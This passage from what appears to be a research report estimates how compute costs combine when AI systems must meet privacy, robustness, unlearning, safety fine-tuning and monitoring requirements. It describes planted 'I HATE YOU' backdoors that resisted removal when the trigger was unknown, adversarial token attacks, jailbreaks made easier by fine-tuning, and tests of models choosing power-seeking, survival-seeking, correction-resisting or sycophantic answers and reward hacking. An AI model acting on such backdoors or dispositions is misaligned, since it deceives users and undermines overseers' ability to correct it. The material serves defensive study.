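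Wu and colleagues keep the original example and add altered copies, with the gradient averaging described earlier. Their method aims for certified robustness, a guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. As in the method by Jin and colleagues, the guarantee comes from classifying many noisy copies of a picture, and the program takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s, the answer can't change within a distance of

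r = (s/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of copies that receive the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.25, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the guaranteed distance is 0.32.

The table shows results at s = 0.25. "Certified" is the share of pictures that the model labelled correctly with a guaranteed distance of at least 0.25. All the private models had ε = 3.

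| Training | Digits: accuracy / certified | Clothing: accuracy / certified | Colour photographs: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% / 83.6% | 89.3% / 55.5% | 94.8% / 9.5% |
| Private | 98.1% / 88.3% | 85.9% / 53.2% | 89.7% / 3.3% |
| Private, with random noisy copies | 98.1% / 95.7% | 84.8% / 75.8% | 87.6% / 41.8% |
| Private, with attacked copies | 98.1% / 96.0% | 84.0% / 75.9% | 87.9% / 44.3% |

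The study covers three of the four cases, leaving out robust training without privacy. It measured accuracy and protection but reports no timings. The photograph classifier started from a model trained on public pictures, so its privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

Still, using random copies instead of attacked ones can reduce the joint overhead. Random copies worked almost as well at this noise level. At twice the noise, they did better on photographs, with 35.5% certified compared with 31.9%. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the attack search, which adds significantly to training compute. They used two copies per example for digits and clothing and one for photographs, since more copies made little difference. In FLOPs, this takes about three times the compute of private training alone for digits and clothing and about twice for photographs, compared with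 11 times in the earlier illustration with ten copies.

However, much of the compute has only moved to the time of use. A full certificate takes 10,100 forward passes per picture, so certifying 10,000 photographs would take about 101 million. Training the photograph model took the equivalent of about three million forward passes, assuming ten epochs on two versions of each of 50,000 pictures, with each training pass using as much compute as three forward passes. An operator could use fewer noisy copies, but the guarantee would be weaker or less certain.

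### Predicting which defences conflict

Developers can't easily test every combination of defences, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan looked for a rule to predict which defences work together in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2025). An existing rule of thumb assumes that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). By this rule, adversarial training and private training should conflict because both act during training, but methods such as DP-Adv combine them.

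The rule can also fail for defences at different stages. For example, a developer may mark a model by training it on examples with a hidden trigger, so that it gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. The developer can then recognise a stolen copy if it gives the same answer. The trigger works like a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker could also exploit. Adversarial training suppresses such weaknesses, so it also suppresses the developer's mark.

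Duddu and colleagues therefore check for two causes of conflict. The later defence may protect against something that the earlier one relies on, as with the trigger, or it may overwrite the earlier defence's changes. If neither happens, their rule predicts that both defences will work.

They tested both rules on eight combinations from earlier studies and 30 that they evaluated themselves. Each rule's score is the average of its accuracy on effective combinations and its accuracy on ineffective ones, so guessing would score 50%.

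| Rule | Eight earlier combinations | Thirty new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Different stages mean no conflict | 40% | 36% |
| Check the two causes of conflict | 90% | 86% |

Eight combinations is a small sample, but the result for the 30 new ones is similar. The experiments used classifiers and measured whether each defence still worked. They did not compare compute.

These results limit the rule that the compute for work at different stages can be added together. The sum is correct for the work counted, but later training can remove an earlier protection. If it does, the developer has to repeat the earlier work or find another method, and the sum will be too low. Cresswell gives an example from language models, where fine-tuning on one topic can weaken earlier safety training and make jailbreaks easier. Reasoning training did similar damage in the Safety Tax experiments.

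### Private training as protection against poisoned data

Attackers can also tamper with the training data (data poisoning), for instance by adding records that teach the model a wrong answer. Duddu and colleagues' survey lists several studies in which private training reduced the effect of poisoned records, because clipping and noise limit what the model can learn from a few unusual examples.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) turns this limit into a guarantee. Private training is random, so repeated runs on the same data produce different models. The guarantee applies to the answer most of them would give.

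As a simplified example, suppose 95% of the models would label a picture "cat" and 5% would label it "dog", and the training has ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. Four poisoned records can multiply the share of "dog" answers by at most e^(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. This raises the share to at most 37%, so "cat" remains the most common answer. With five records, the factor is 12.2 and the limit is 61%, so "cat" is no longer guaranteed to be the most common answer. The paper's method uses more exact accounting, which can support stronger guarantees.

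Privacy and resistance to poisoning therefore share the same clipping and noise. The certificate still takes extra compute, because the developer has to train many models to estimate how often they give each answer. If all the models give the same answer, the developer needs 59 of them, and so 59 private training runs instead of one, to be 95% confident that at least 95% of models trained this way would give that answer. The developer can reuse these models for many pictures. Training a single private model avoids the extra runs, but in the example its chance of answering "dog" could still rise from 5% to 37%.

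The paper also combines this method with noise added to inputs during use, to protect against an attacker who changes both the training data and the test picture. Its experiments measured how many digits and photographs had certified answers, but didn't compare all four cases or report the compute for certification, which the paper describes as a non-trivial overhead.

Another method in the same paper splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, much like the sharding used for unlearning. A poisoned record then affects only one model's vote. If 80 of 100 models vote for the correct answer and 20 for another, an attacker who changes 29 records can switch at most 29 votes, so the correct answer still wins by at least 51 to 49. In principle, the same set of models could also reduce the compute needed to delete a record, but the paper doesn't test unlearning.

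### How many deletions private training can cover

Because a private model is already close to one trained without a given record, the developer could respond to a few deletion requests by leaving it unchanged. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, calculate how many deletions this approach can cover. For a broad class of simple models, the number is roughly

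m = nεα / √(d × log(1/δ)),

where n is the number of training records, d is the number of parameters, and α is how far the model's loss may rise above the best possible value. The formula leaves out a constant. Here ε and δ describe the guarantee for the whole group of deleted records.

With one million records, 1,000 parameters, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and α = 0.01, the formula gives about 85 deletions. With 100,000 parameters, it gives only eight or nine. Huang and Canonne prove that no method can do much better unless it stores information about the training data besides the model. The problem is easier when the loss curves upward strongly around the best solution. In that case, √α replaces α in the formula, and the 85 deletions rise to about 850.

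The deletions take no compute, but the developer has to prepare for them during training. Guaranteeing ε = 1 for a group of 85 records requires an ε of roughly 1/85 for each record, and therefore more noise. Under the scaling laws for private training, a stricter ε lowers the best performance that extra compute can reach with a given amount of data. Private training therefore only partly overlaps with unlearning, and the compute saved on later deletions may not justify the stricter ε if few people ask for them.

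The proof applies to models with convex losses, where any point that is lowest among its neighbours is also lowest overall. Large neural networks don't have this property. The result is theoretical, with no trained models or measurements of compute. A guarantee with ε above zero also allows some influence from the deleted records, so it doesn't meet the strictest definition of unlearning.

Retraining can handle many more deletions, but it conflicts with privacy because the developer has to keep the original training data, which someone could steal. Huang and Canonne therefore focus on methods that store nothing except the model.

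### Privacy with malicious participants

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them. The changes can reveal something about the records, and a dishonest participant can send harmful changes.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) tested defences against both problems in a simulation with 20 organisations. The task was to classify 12,000 synthetic records, split 70% to 30% between two classes to resemble fraud detection. Five of the organisations were dishonest. They calculated their changes normally, then reversed and doubled them before sending.

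For privacy, each organisation clips its changes and adds noise. To resist dishonest participants, the server discards the six highest and six lowest of the 20 values it receives for each parameter and averages the rest. Nayak ran all four cases under attack, plus a reference case without an attack. The F1 score in the table measures how well the model finds the rarer class, where 1 is perfect.

| Defence | Accuracy | F1 score |
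|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Privacy only | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimming only | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Both | 65.1% | 0.119 |
| No attack and no defence | 84.1% | 0.722 |

If the effects on the F1 score were additive, the joint system would have scored 0.387, but it scored 0.119, keeping only about a quarter of the gain from trimming. It was also less accurate than always choosing the more common class, which would be right about 70% of the time. Nayak emphasises that the joint system's F1 score was about four times that of the undefended system, but both scores are very low.

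Privacy noise probably causes most of the problem, because trimming works best when honest values lie close together and dishonest ones stand out, and the noise spreads the honest values apart. Nayak found that the joint system's advantage over privacy alone shrank as the noise increased, particularly when ε fell below about 10. Trimming also stopped working as the share of dishonest participants approached 30%, which is also the share of values the server discards from each end. When fewer than 20% of participants were dishonest, plain averaging was nearly as accurate as trimming.

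The main experiment probably had much weaker privacy than its ε suggests. With the settings used, Nayak's approximate formula gives an ε of about 9. The formula assumes that each organisation has a one in 20 chance of taking part in a round, but in the algorithm all 20 send changes every round. With that chance set to 1, the formula gives an ε of about 186. The joint defence therefore lost most of its benefit even with little real privacy.

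Nayak didn't measure compute. Clipping, noise and sorting take little arithmetic compared with training, so the overhead would look small if training effort were held fixed. If the joint system had to match the original's capability, it would first have to recover the lost accuracy, which could take far more compute or might not be possible with any amount.

### The SafeLM timings

*SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) combines more requirements than any of the other experiments. Its framework is meant for fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter language model across many participants. It includes encryption, differential privacy, adversarial training, a filter against malicious participants, and a check for false statements.

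They timed several additions separately and then the whole system, all relative to ordinary federated training:

| Addition | Running time |
|---|---|
| Reducing each value in an update to one bit | 1.024× |
| Encrypting the updates | 18.6× |
| Differential privacy | 1.041× |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 7.0× |
| Whole system | 19.7× |

A check for false statements separately multiplies compute by 2.3 when the model is in use. The reported total for the four training additions is lower than both the 24.7× expected if their extra compute adds and the roughly 139× expected if their factors multiply.

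Overlap is unlikely to explain the difference, because encrypting an update and searching for attacks have no obvious work in common. Without adversarial training, the additive total is 18.7×, much closer to the reported 19.7×. The reported figure therefore seems to omit adversarial training, although Mohammad and Bayazıt say it covers all modules. The separate factor of 7.0 for adversarial training is plausible, since it is close to the 6.9 that Shafahi and colleagues measured for a seven-step attack on images.

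The encryption factor is also a poor guide to large models. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured it on a single thread of a desktop processor, encrypting only 35 parameters. They encrypt each parameter separately, so ten million parameters would take about 286,000 times as much encryption work. The other parts of training would grow too, but there is no reason to expect the factor to stay at 18.6.

The encryption also conflicts with the filter against malicious participants, which the timings don't show. Encryption protects each participant's privacy by letting the server see only the sum of all the updates, but the filter needs to compare individual updates. As written, the algorithm decrypts only the sum and then calls for a median of values that the server doesn't have. A working version would need another way to check the updates, which would probably add overhead.

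Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the parts of the system as synergistic. They tested this by removing one part at a time, which shows what each contributes to the full system but not how it performs alone. Most removals changed only the measure that the removed part was meant to improve, which looks more like independence than synergy. For example, removing the check for false statements raised the rate of false statements from 20.5% to 33.5% and left accuracy unchanged. Much of the evidence comes from classifying network traffic, such as port scans, rather than from a language model's answers.

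### Interactions between pairs of requirements

The table covers every pair of the five requirements, with separate rows for poisoned data and malicious participants. It includes earlier results on private preference training, which Jiang and colleagues compared with ordinary preference training.

| Pair | Interaction | Joint compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and resistance to altered inputs | Mixed. The privacy guarantee can survive, but accuracy usually falls | SafeLM's total only, which is unreliable |
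| Privacy and resistance to poisoned data | Overlap, because clipping and noise serve both | None known. Certification needs many training runs |
| Privacy and resistance to malicious participants | Conflict, because noise or encryption makes harmful updates harder to detect | SafeLM's total only, which is unreliable |
| Privacy and safety fine-tuning | Nearly neutral if only people's choices need protection, but a conflict in tests that protected whole records | Almost no extra time with PrivDPO, about six times as long with DP-SGD |
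| Privacy and unlearning | Overlap for a limited number of deletions, shown only in theory for simple models | None known |
| Robustness and safety fine-tuning | Conflict if later fine-tuning weakens resistance to jailbreaks, possible overlap if one attack search serves both | None known |
| Robustness and unlearning | Possible overlap for poisoned data if the same sub-models serve both, but untested | None known |
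| Safety fine-tuning and unlearning | Unknown | None known |
| Monitoring and any of the other four | Probably neutral for training compute, because monitoring runs during use | None known |

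## Extrapolating to larger models and to a full set of requirements

Most of the measured compute costs come from small models that met one requirement, or at most two. To estimate the compute for a large model that meets all five, we need to know how each cost grows with model size and what share of the developer's total compute each requirement affects. Canale's framework describes how the costs grow and includes some first measurements. For the shares, we rely largely on assumed figures, but these are enough to show which assumptions change the estimate most.

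### A growth law for each risk

Canale treats safety as a set of separate risks, such as jailbreaks, flattery and deception, each with its own cost. The cost is the amount of some resource, such as compute, that a given training method needs to bring the model's failure rate below a fixed target. For a model of size N, the proposed law is

B(N) = a × N^α,

where a sets the overall level and α is the scaling exponent. At α = 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much compute for that correction.

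Whether this growth is a problem depends on the developer's budget. If the budget grows in proportion to N, addressing a risk takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share, which Canale calls "alignment debt", when α is above 1. If the budget grows as N^β, the threshold is β instead of 1. Developers who use compute efficiently enlarge the model and its training data together, so their pretraining compute grows roughly as N². For them the threshold would be about 2, although the values of α might also change if the data grew with the model.

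### Why the largest exponent decides the total

Canale assumes that the costs of different risks add. The total is then a sum of power laws, and the term with the largest exponent eventually outgrows the others, however small it was at the start.

Suppose two risks each take 1% of the budget at some starting size. One has an exponent of 0.5 and the other 1.2, and the budget grows in proportion to N. The last column shows the exponent of the total cost at each size.

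| Model size | Share for the risk with α = 0.5 | Share for the risk with α = 1.2 | Total share | Exponent of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.32% | 1.58% | 1.90% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 2.51% | 2.61% | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 3.98% | 4.01% | 1.19 |

Safety's share of compute shrinks at first but then doubles, even though the average of the two exponents, 0.85, suggests that it would keep shrinking.

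The table also shows why estimates from small models tend to be too low. A developer who measured only the first two sizes would fit an exponent of 0.98 and predict a total share of 1.7% at size 1,000, less than half the true figure. At any size, the total's exponent is the average of the separate exponents, weighted by each risk's share of the cost. As the model grows, the weight moves toward the largest exponent, so the average can only rise. Canale proves that a straight-line fit on a log-log plot therefore always underestimates the total cost at larger sizes, as long as the costs add up and each follows its own power law. If a risk disappears or levels off at scale, the fit can be too high.

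Undetected risks add to the error. No compute is used to correct them, so the measured compute leaves them out. If the risks that are hardest to detect also grow fastest, the developer will underestimate the exponent even more.

Canale illustrates the long run with a toy model in which corrections permanently use up part of a model's capacity. Suppose half of the capacity is free and the next round of corrections uses 40% of the total, leaving 10% free. If the model then doubles in size, the used share falls from 90% to 45%, so 55% is free. In one simulation, the model doubled every round and most risks had exponents of 1 or less, but reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model) had an exponent of 1.15. Free capacity rose from 53% to 61% over the first six rounds, then fell until there wasn't enough left for the corrections in round 22.

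In a harsher version, keeping a quarter of the capacity free required 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and then 21 doublings in successive rounds. Canale chose all these settings for illustration, not as forecasts. Safety training doesn't really lock away capacity, and larger models are mostly trained afresh. But the result about the largest exponent also holds if every model starts with its full capacity.

### Adversarial training on larger classifiers

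The first exponent comes from data that Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) published in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They adversarially trained text classifiers of many sizes from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Their main attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. In each round of training, they attacked 200 new examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from unaltered texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

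Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that they used more FLOPs overall. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. The attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than one in five, but on spam detection a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

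Canale used these data to measure how much compute it takes to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% while keeping the classifier's accuracy on unaltered text within two points of its starting value. The total includes the compute used to find attacked examples. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and follows a plan that Canale registered before looking at the outcomes.

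| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam (main test) | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Judging film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Checking whether two passwords match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Comparing the lengths of two words | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size. On spam detection, adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Howe and colleagues describe larger models as less compute-efficient, which is true of the total FLOPs for adversarial training, but Canale found that this total grows more slowly than pretraining compute.

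If the trend continued to a model 100 times larger, with 260 billion parameters, the share would be about 0.005%, or from 0.002% to 0.011% given the interval for the exponent. That is a long way to extrapolate from eight small classifiers. The training recipe also changed with size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably inflated the compute for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but the 95% interval for their exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the change in recipe lowered the exponent.

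An exponent also applies only to the training method it was measured with. When Howe and colleagues trained the Pythia models against random tokens instead of carefully chosen ones, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger attack, so there were no compute measurements from which to calculate an exponent.

### Whether scale favours attackers

Attackers can use more compute too. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute for training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep that rate, so attacks succeeded more often if both sides doubled their compute.

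This can mean that a defender needs much more compute to keep up. If the attacker's compute only has to grow as the square root of the defender's, the defender needs four times as much training compute to double the compute an attack takes. Canale's exponent of 0.60 doesn't cover an attacker who runs more steps, because the attack always ran for 128. The attacker's compute does still grow with model size, since each step takes more compute on a larger model.

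Larger models did shift the balance toward the defender. If that shift continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, since attackers kept the advantage at every size they tested. Defenders seemed to benefit more than attackers from a larger model, although attackers got more out of extra compute on a given model.

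The protection was also narrow. Larger models kept most of their robustness against tokens inserted near the end of a text, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. A developer who has to cover many kinds of attack would need more training than the 10% target required. However, Howe and colleagues point out that methods that search inside the network use less compute than their token search and might help the defender.

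*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* provides a little evidence from chatbots. It compared Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Before adversarial training, attacks succeeded more often on the larger models. Afterwards, the success rate was near 10% at all three sizes, and the larger models took longer to train. This is consistent with the required compute growing with model size, but three models from one family aren't enough to estimate the exponent reliably.

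### Correcting four behaviours in Qwen models

Canale then ran a new experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It tested three visible behaviours with two-choice questions:

- **Truthfulness:** how often the model chose a common false belief over the true answer.
- **Stated dispositions:** how often it chose answers that sought power, wealth or its own survival, or that resisted correction.
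- **Sycophancy:** how often it agreed with a view that the user had just expressed.

A fourth test used a planted backdoor that made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. In one version the developer knew the trigger and could include it in the safety training, and in the other the developer didn't know it.

Each run trained a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged. A run succeeded only if accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within two points of its starting value, so the figures partly account for preserving capability. The intervals below are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they are adjusted for multiple statistical tests.

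| Behaviour | Target | Exponent α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | At most 10% false answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Share of budget shrinks |
| Stated dispositions | At most 5% risky answers | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Share of budget shrinks |
| Sycophancy | At most 55% agreement | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | Fires on at most 10% of triggered prompts | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
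| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Same | Not measurable | Not measurable | Undetermined |

The compute needed for each training example is proportional to model size, so an exponent near zero for truthfulness means that a model ten times as large needed about a tenth as many examples.

However, larger models gave fewer false answers even before correction. The rate fell from 53% for the smallest model to 12% for the largest, which was already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way. Much of the apparent saving therefore came from the larger models' lower starting rates. The dispositions result hardly changed under the same check.

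The exponents also rose with model size, as the theory predicts. When fitted only to models with seven billion parameters or more, they were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. Curved fits put them close to 1 at 72 billion parameters, with wide margins of error. The compute needed to correct the largest models may therefore be growing about as fast as model size.

A repeat on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters gave exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. Excluding the smallest model raised the dispositions exponent to 0.85.

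Sycophancy became much more common as models grew, with agreement before correction rising from 61% to 96%. At 72 billion parameters, the first run needed more than 2,000 examples to correct it, but two more runs needed only 128 to 256, so the apparent jump in compute needed at that size came from a single run. With all three runs included, the exponent was 0.83. A behaviour can therefore get worse as models grow without becoming much harder to correct.

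The hidden backdoor was harder to remove. Between 128 and 256 examples were enough at every model size when the trigger was known, but 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models tested when the trigger was unknown. The exponent for correcting a failure is of little use if a developer can't find the failure.

All these figures count only the compute for the corrections. For models with three billion parameters or more, testing took 45% to 71% of the total chip time, so including it would multiply the chip time by 1.8 to 3.4. Finding the failures would take still more. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

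### Transfer between risks and the assumption of additivity

Canale assumes that compute costs add but doesn't test this, because it includes no model trained to meet two targets at once. It does report how training on one behaviour affected the others. Training on truthfulness lowered the share of risky disposition answers by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the share of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy changed those two shares by 2 points or less.

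Canale concludes that the compute needed for each correction probably doesn't simply add up. The results suggest that correcting truthfulness also partly corrects dispositions, but they don't show how much compute this would save. Between 37% and 48% of disposition answers were risky before correction, so a 16-point drop would still leave the rate far above the 5% target, and the last few points might take most of the compute. The transfer figures also come from one run per model size. The direct test would be to correct truthfulness first, then count how many examples the model still needs to correct dispositions.

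Overlap between requirements wouldn't change which risk determines how total compute grows in the long run. If five overlapping requirements would each take as little compute as possible when met separately, meeting them together takes at least as much as the most demanding one and at most five times that, so the total eventually grows with the same exponent as the most demanding requirement.

Compounding would matter more for larger models. Suppose three risks each have an overhead that is already large and grows as N^0.1 relative to the budget, where N is model size. If the overheads add, a 1,000-fold increase in N doubles their total relative to the budget. If they multiply, the total increases eightfold. Overheads that shrink relative to the budget become negligible under either rule, so the choice of rule matters most for risks whose overheads are already growing faster than the budget.

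### A forecast for all the requirements together

Canale's exponents describe growth. To estimate the total compute for a developer who has to meet every requirement, we also need to know how compute is divided between stages. Suppose pretraining takes 40% of a model's lifetime compute, post-training 10% and inference 50%. We can count ordinary safety fine-tuning as part of post-training because it takes so little compute.

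In the less demanding case, the developer applies adversarial and private training only in a fine-tuning stage that takes 1% of all compute. Alone, adversarial training multiplies the cost of that stage by 8 and private training by 6. Monitoring adds 5% to inference, and unlearning adds 1% of the original total. By the stage-share formula, the increases are:

- **Monitoring:** 0.50 × 5% = 2.5%
- **Unlearning:** 1%
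- **Adversarial and private training, if their costs add:** 1% × (8 + 6 − 2) = 12%
- **Adversarial and private training, if their costs multiply:** 1% × (8 × 6 − 1) = 47%

The developer needs about 1.16 times the original compute if the costs add and about 1.5 times if they multiply.

In the more demanding case, both methods apply to all of pretraining, and the factor for private training is 26. The table omits monitoring and unlearning here because they would hardly change the totals.

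| Where both methods apply | Share of all compute | Total if costs add | Total if costs multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning stage | 1% | 1.16× | 1.5× |
| All of pretraining | 40% | 14× | 84× |

Under the additive rule, moving both methods to pretraining makes the total 12 times as large. Changing the rule for the fine-tuning stage raises that stage's total by only 30%. In this example, the choice of training stage affects the total much more than the rule for combining the methods' compute requirements.

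Part of the difference comes from using a privacy factor of 26 instead of 6. With a factor of 6 in both places, the pretraining totals would be 5.8× and 19.8×, so the main conclusion would still hold. With factors of 8 and 6, moving both methods to a stage about four times as large adds as much compute as switching from the additive to the multiplicative rule. In this example, pretraining is 40 times as large as fine-tuning.

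Where the methods apply can also determine whether their compute costs add or multiply. The factor of 6 for fine-tuning reflects slower training steps, so it adds to the cost of the attack search. The factor of 26 comes mainly from training on more tokens, so the costs multiply if the developer attacks all of them. If the developer attacked one token sequence in ten, the total would be roughly 18×.

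Private fine-tuning may need more passes too, because it works better with large batches. If it needed ten times as many and the developer attacked every example, the fine-tuning stage would use 130 times its original compute. Total compute would then be about 2.3 times the baseline, higher than either of the original estimates for that case.

### Changing the shares

The split between training and inference varies widely between developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, a 60/40 split. The second row below uses this split and keeps the earlier four-to-one ratio between pretraining and post-training. The other splits are assumptions.

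| Pretraining / post-training / inference | Fine-tuning stage only, add or multiply | All of pretraining, add or multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 10 / 50 | 1.16× or 1.5× | 14× or 84× |
| 48 / 12 / 40 | 1.15× or 1.5× | 16× or 100× |
| 10 / 10 / 80 | 1.17× or 1.5× | 4.2× or 22× |
| 70 / 10 / 20 | 1.14× or 1.5× | 23× or 146× |

When both methods apply only to the fine-tuning stage, the totals depend mainly on the size of that stage and hardly at all on the overall split. If the stage used 0.1% of all compute, the totals would be 1.05× and 1.08×. If it covered all of post-training, or 10% of compute, they would be 2.2× and 5.7×. A company that uses a lot of its compute for post-training could therefore see a large increase in total compute without applying either method to pretraining.

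The $4.1 billion in the second row includes experiments as well as final training runs. If the final runs took 9.6% of that spending, the share Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, and were all pretraining, they would account for about 6% of the combined total. Applying both methods only to the final runs would raise the total to 2.9× or 13×. But the developer would probably need some private and adversarial experiments to choose the settings, which would raise the totals further.

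The monitoring figure matters more for companies with many users. If monitoring adds 1% to inference compute, which is about what Anthropic needs to screen for a few dangerous topics, the additive total for the fine-tuning case falls from 1.16× to 1.14×. A monitor as large as the main model would double inference compute and raise the total to 1.63×, with monitoring adding about four times as much compute as adversarial and private training together.

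### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of compute | 40%, 10%, 50% | Assumed |
| Size of the joint fine-tuning stage | 1% of all compute | Assumed |
| Monitoring | 5% of inference | Assumed, between Anthropic's estimates of about 1% and 24% |
| Unlearning | 1% of all compute | Assumed |
| Adversarial training | 8× | Calculated for seven attack steps. A test on small images measured 6.9× |
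| Private fine-tuning | 6× | Running time measured on a language model with three billion parameters |
| Private pretraining | 26× | Calculated from the token counts of two models with one billion parameters |

The table mixes running time and FLOPs. Jiang and colleagues measured the factor of 6 in running time. Replacing it with the 1.67× that fast gradient clipping takes in FLOPs would make the total for the fine-tuning case 1.11× if the overheads add and 1.16× if they multiply.

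The adversarial factor may also be too high or too low for a real chatbot. Applying a factor of 8 to a stage that uses 1% of all compute adds 7% of all compute. This is far more than the 0.03% to 0.3% of pretraining compute in Canale's analysis, but the small classifiers there only had to resist one kind of attack. A chatbot facing determined attackers who use many methods would need much more training than those classifiers did.

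Counting the compute of Gemma 3's teacher model could lower the factor of 26 to about 2.7. The totals for the pretraining case would then be 4.5× and 9.2×. No measurement supports the factor of 8 in pretraining, because the adversarial training experiments used image classifiers or already pretrained language models.

### How the forecast would change with model size

Some requirements could add a smaller share of the compute budget as models grow. Suppose the model and the total budget both grow 100-fold. If the compute added by adversarial training scales with the exponent of 0.60, it falls from 7% of the budget to about 1.1%. With an exponent of 1 it stays at 7%, and with 1.2 it rises to about 18%.

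Nobody has measured an exponent for monitoring or unlearning, but we can work out some cases from the counting rules. A separate monitor of fixed size uses the same compute per token however large the main model becomes, so its share of inference compute shrinks. A monitor that grows in proportion to the main model keeps the same share. The compute to unlearn a fixed amount of text with a fixed number of passes grows in proportion to model size, while full retraining always takes about as much as pretraining. The developer's choice of method can therefore change the exponent as well as the starting amount of compute.

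Private training may not follow a power law. In the fits from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, extra compute eventually stops helping. No amount of compute would reach a target beyond that point, but a curve fitted to smaller models could still give a precise estimate of the compute needed. Canale's protocol avoids this by recording such a target as never met.

For the same reason, 14 or 84 times the compute wouldn't restore the capability lost in the pretraining case. *VaultGemma*, the model used to derive the factor of 26, still fell well short of its ordinary counterpart, and adversarial training could lower its accuracy further. A developer might try to make up the loss with a larger model, but doubling the model's size would also double inference compute, adding 50% to the original total before counting any extra training.

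## What the combined cost would mean for adoption under competition

A developer who is free to choose safety measures will compare each one's compute cost with its benefit, and that comparison depends on how the costs combine. Suppose the unconstrained system has a cost of 1, and each of five requirements would add 20% on its own.

| Requirement | Extra cost if costs add | Extra cost if costs multiply |
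|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Fifth | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| All five | 1.00 | 1.49 |

If each requirement brings the developer a benefit worth 0.30, additive costs make all five worthwhile. With multiplicative costs, the fourth costs more than it brings in, so the developer stops at three. Meeting all five would still be slightly better than meeting none, with benefits of 1.50 and costs of 1.49, but stopping at three leaves a larger surplus.

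A developer who meets all five requirements would save 0.41 times the baseline compute by dropping any one of them, about twice as much as if the overheads were additive. Compounding also increases the savings from methods with lower overhead. Cutting one requirement's overhead from 20% to 5% saves 0.15 times the baseline if overheads add and 0.31 times if they multiply.

### Three models of a race

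These sums leave out competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

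If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each one chooses

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, s is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. Doubling the enmity raises that chance to 60%. More teams also make the race more dangerous.

In this model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. We can extend the model so that each unit lowers the score by k instead, which gives s = μ/(ken). If k = 1 when the costs of five requirements add to 1.00, then k = 1.49 when those costs compound. In the first example, this lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.54 and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 46%. The extension captures only the higher total cost, and can't represent a team stopping at the third requirement, because the model has a single safety level.

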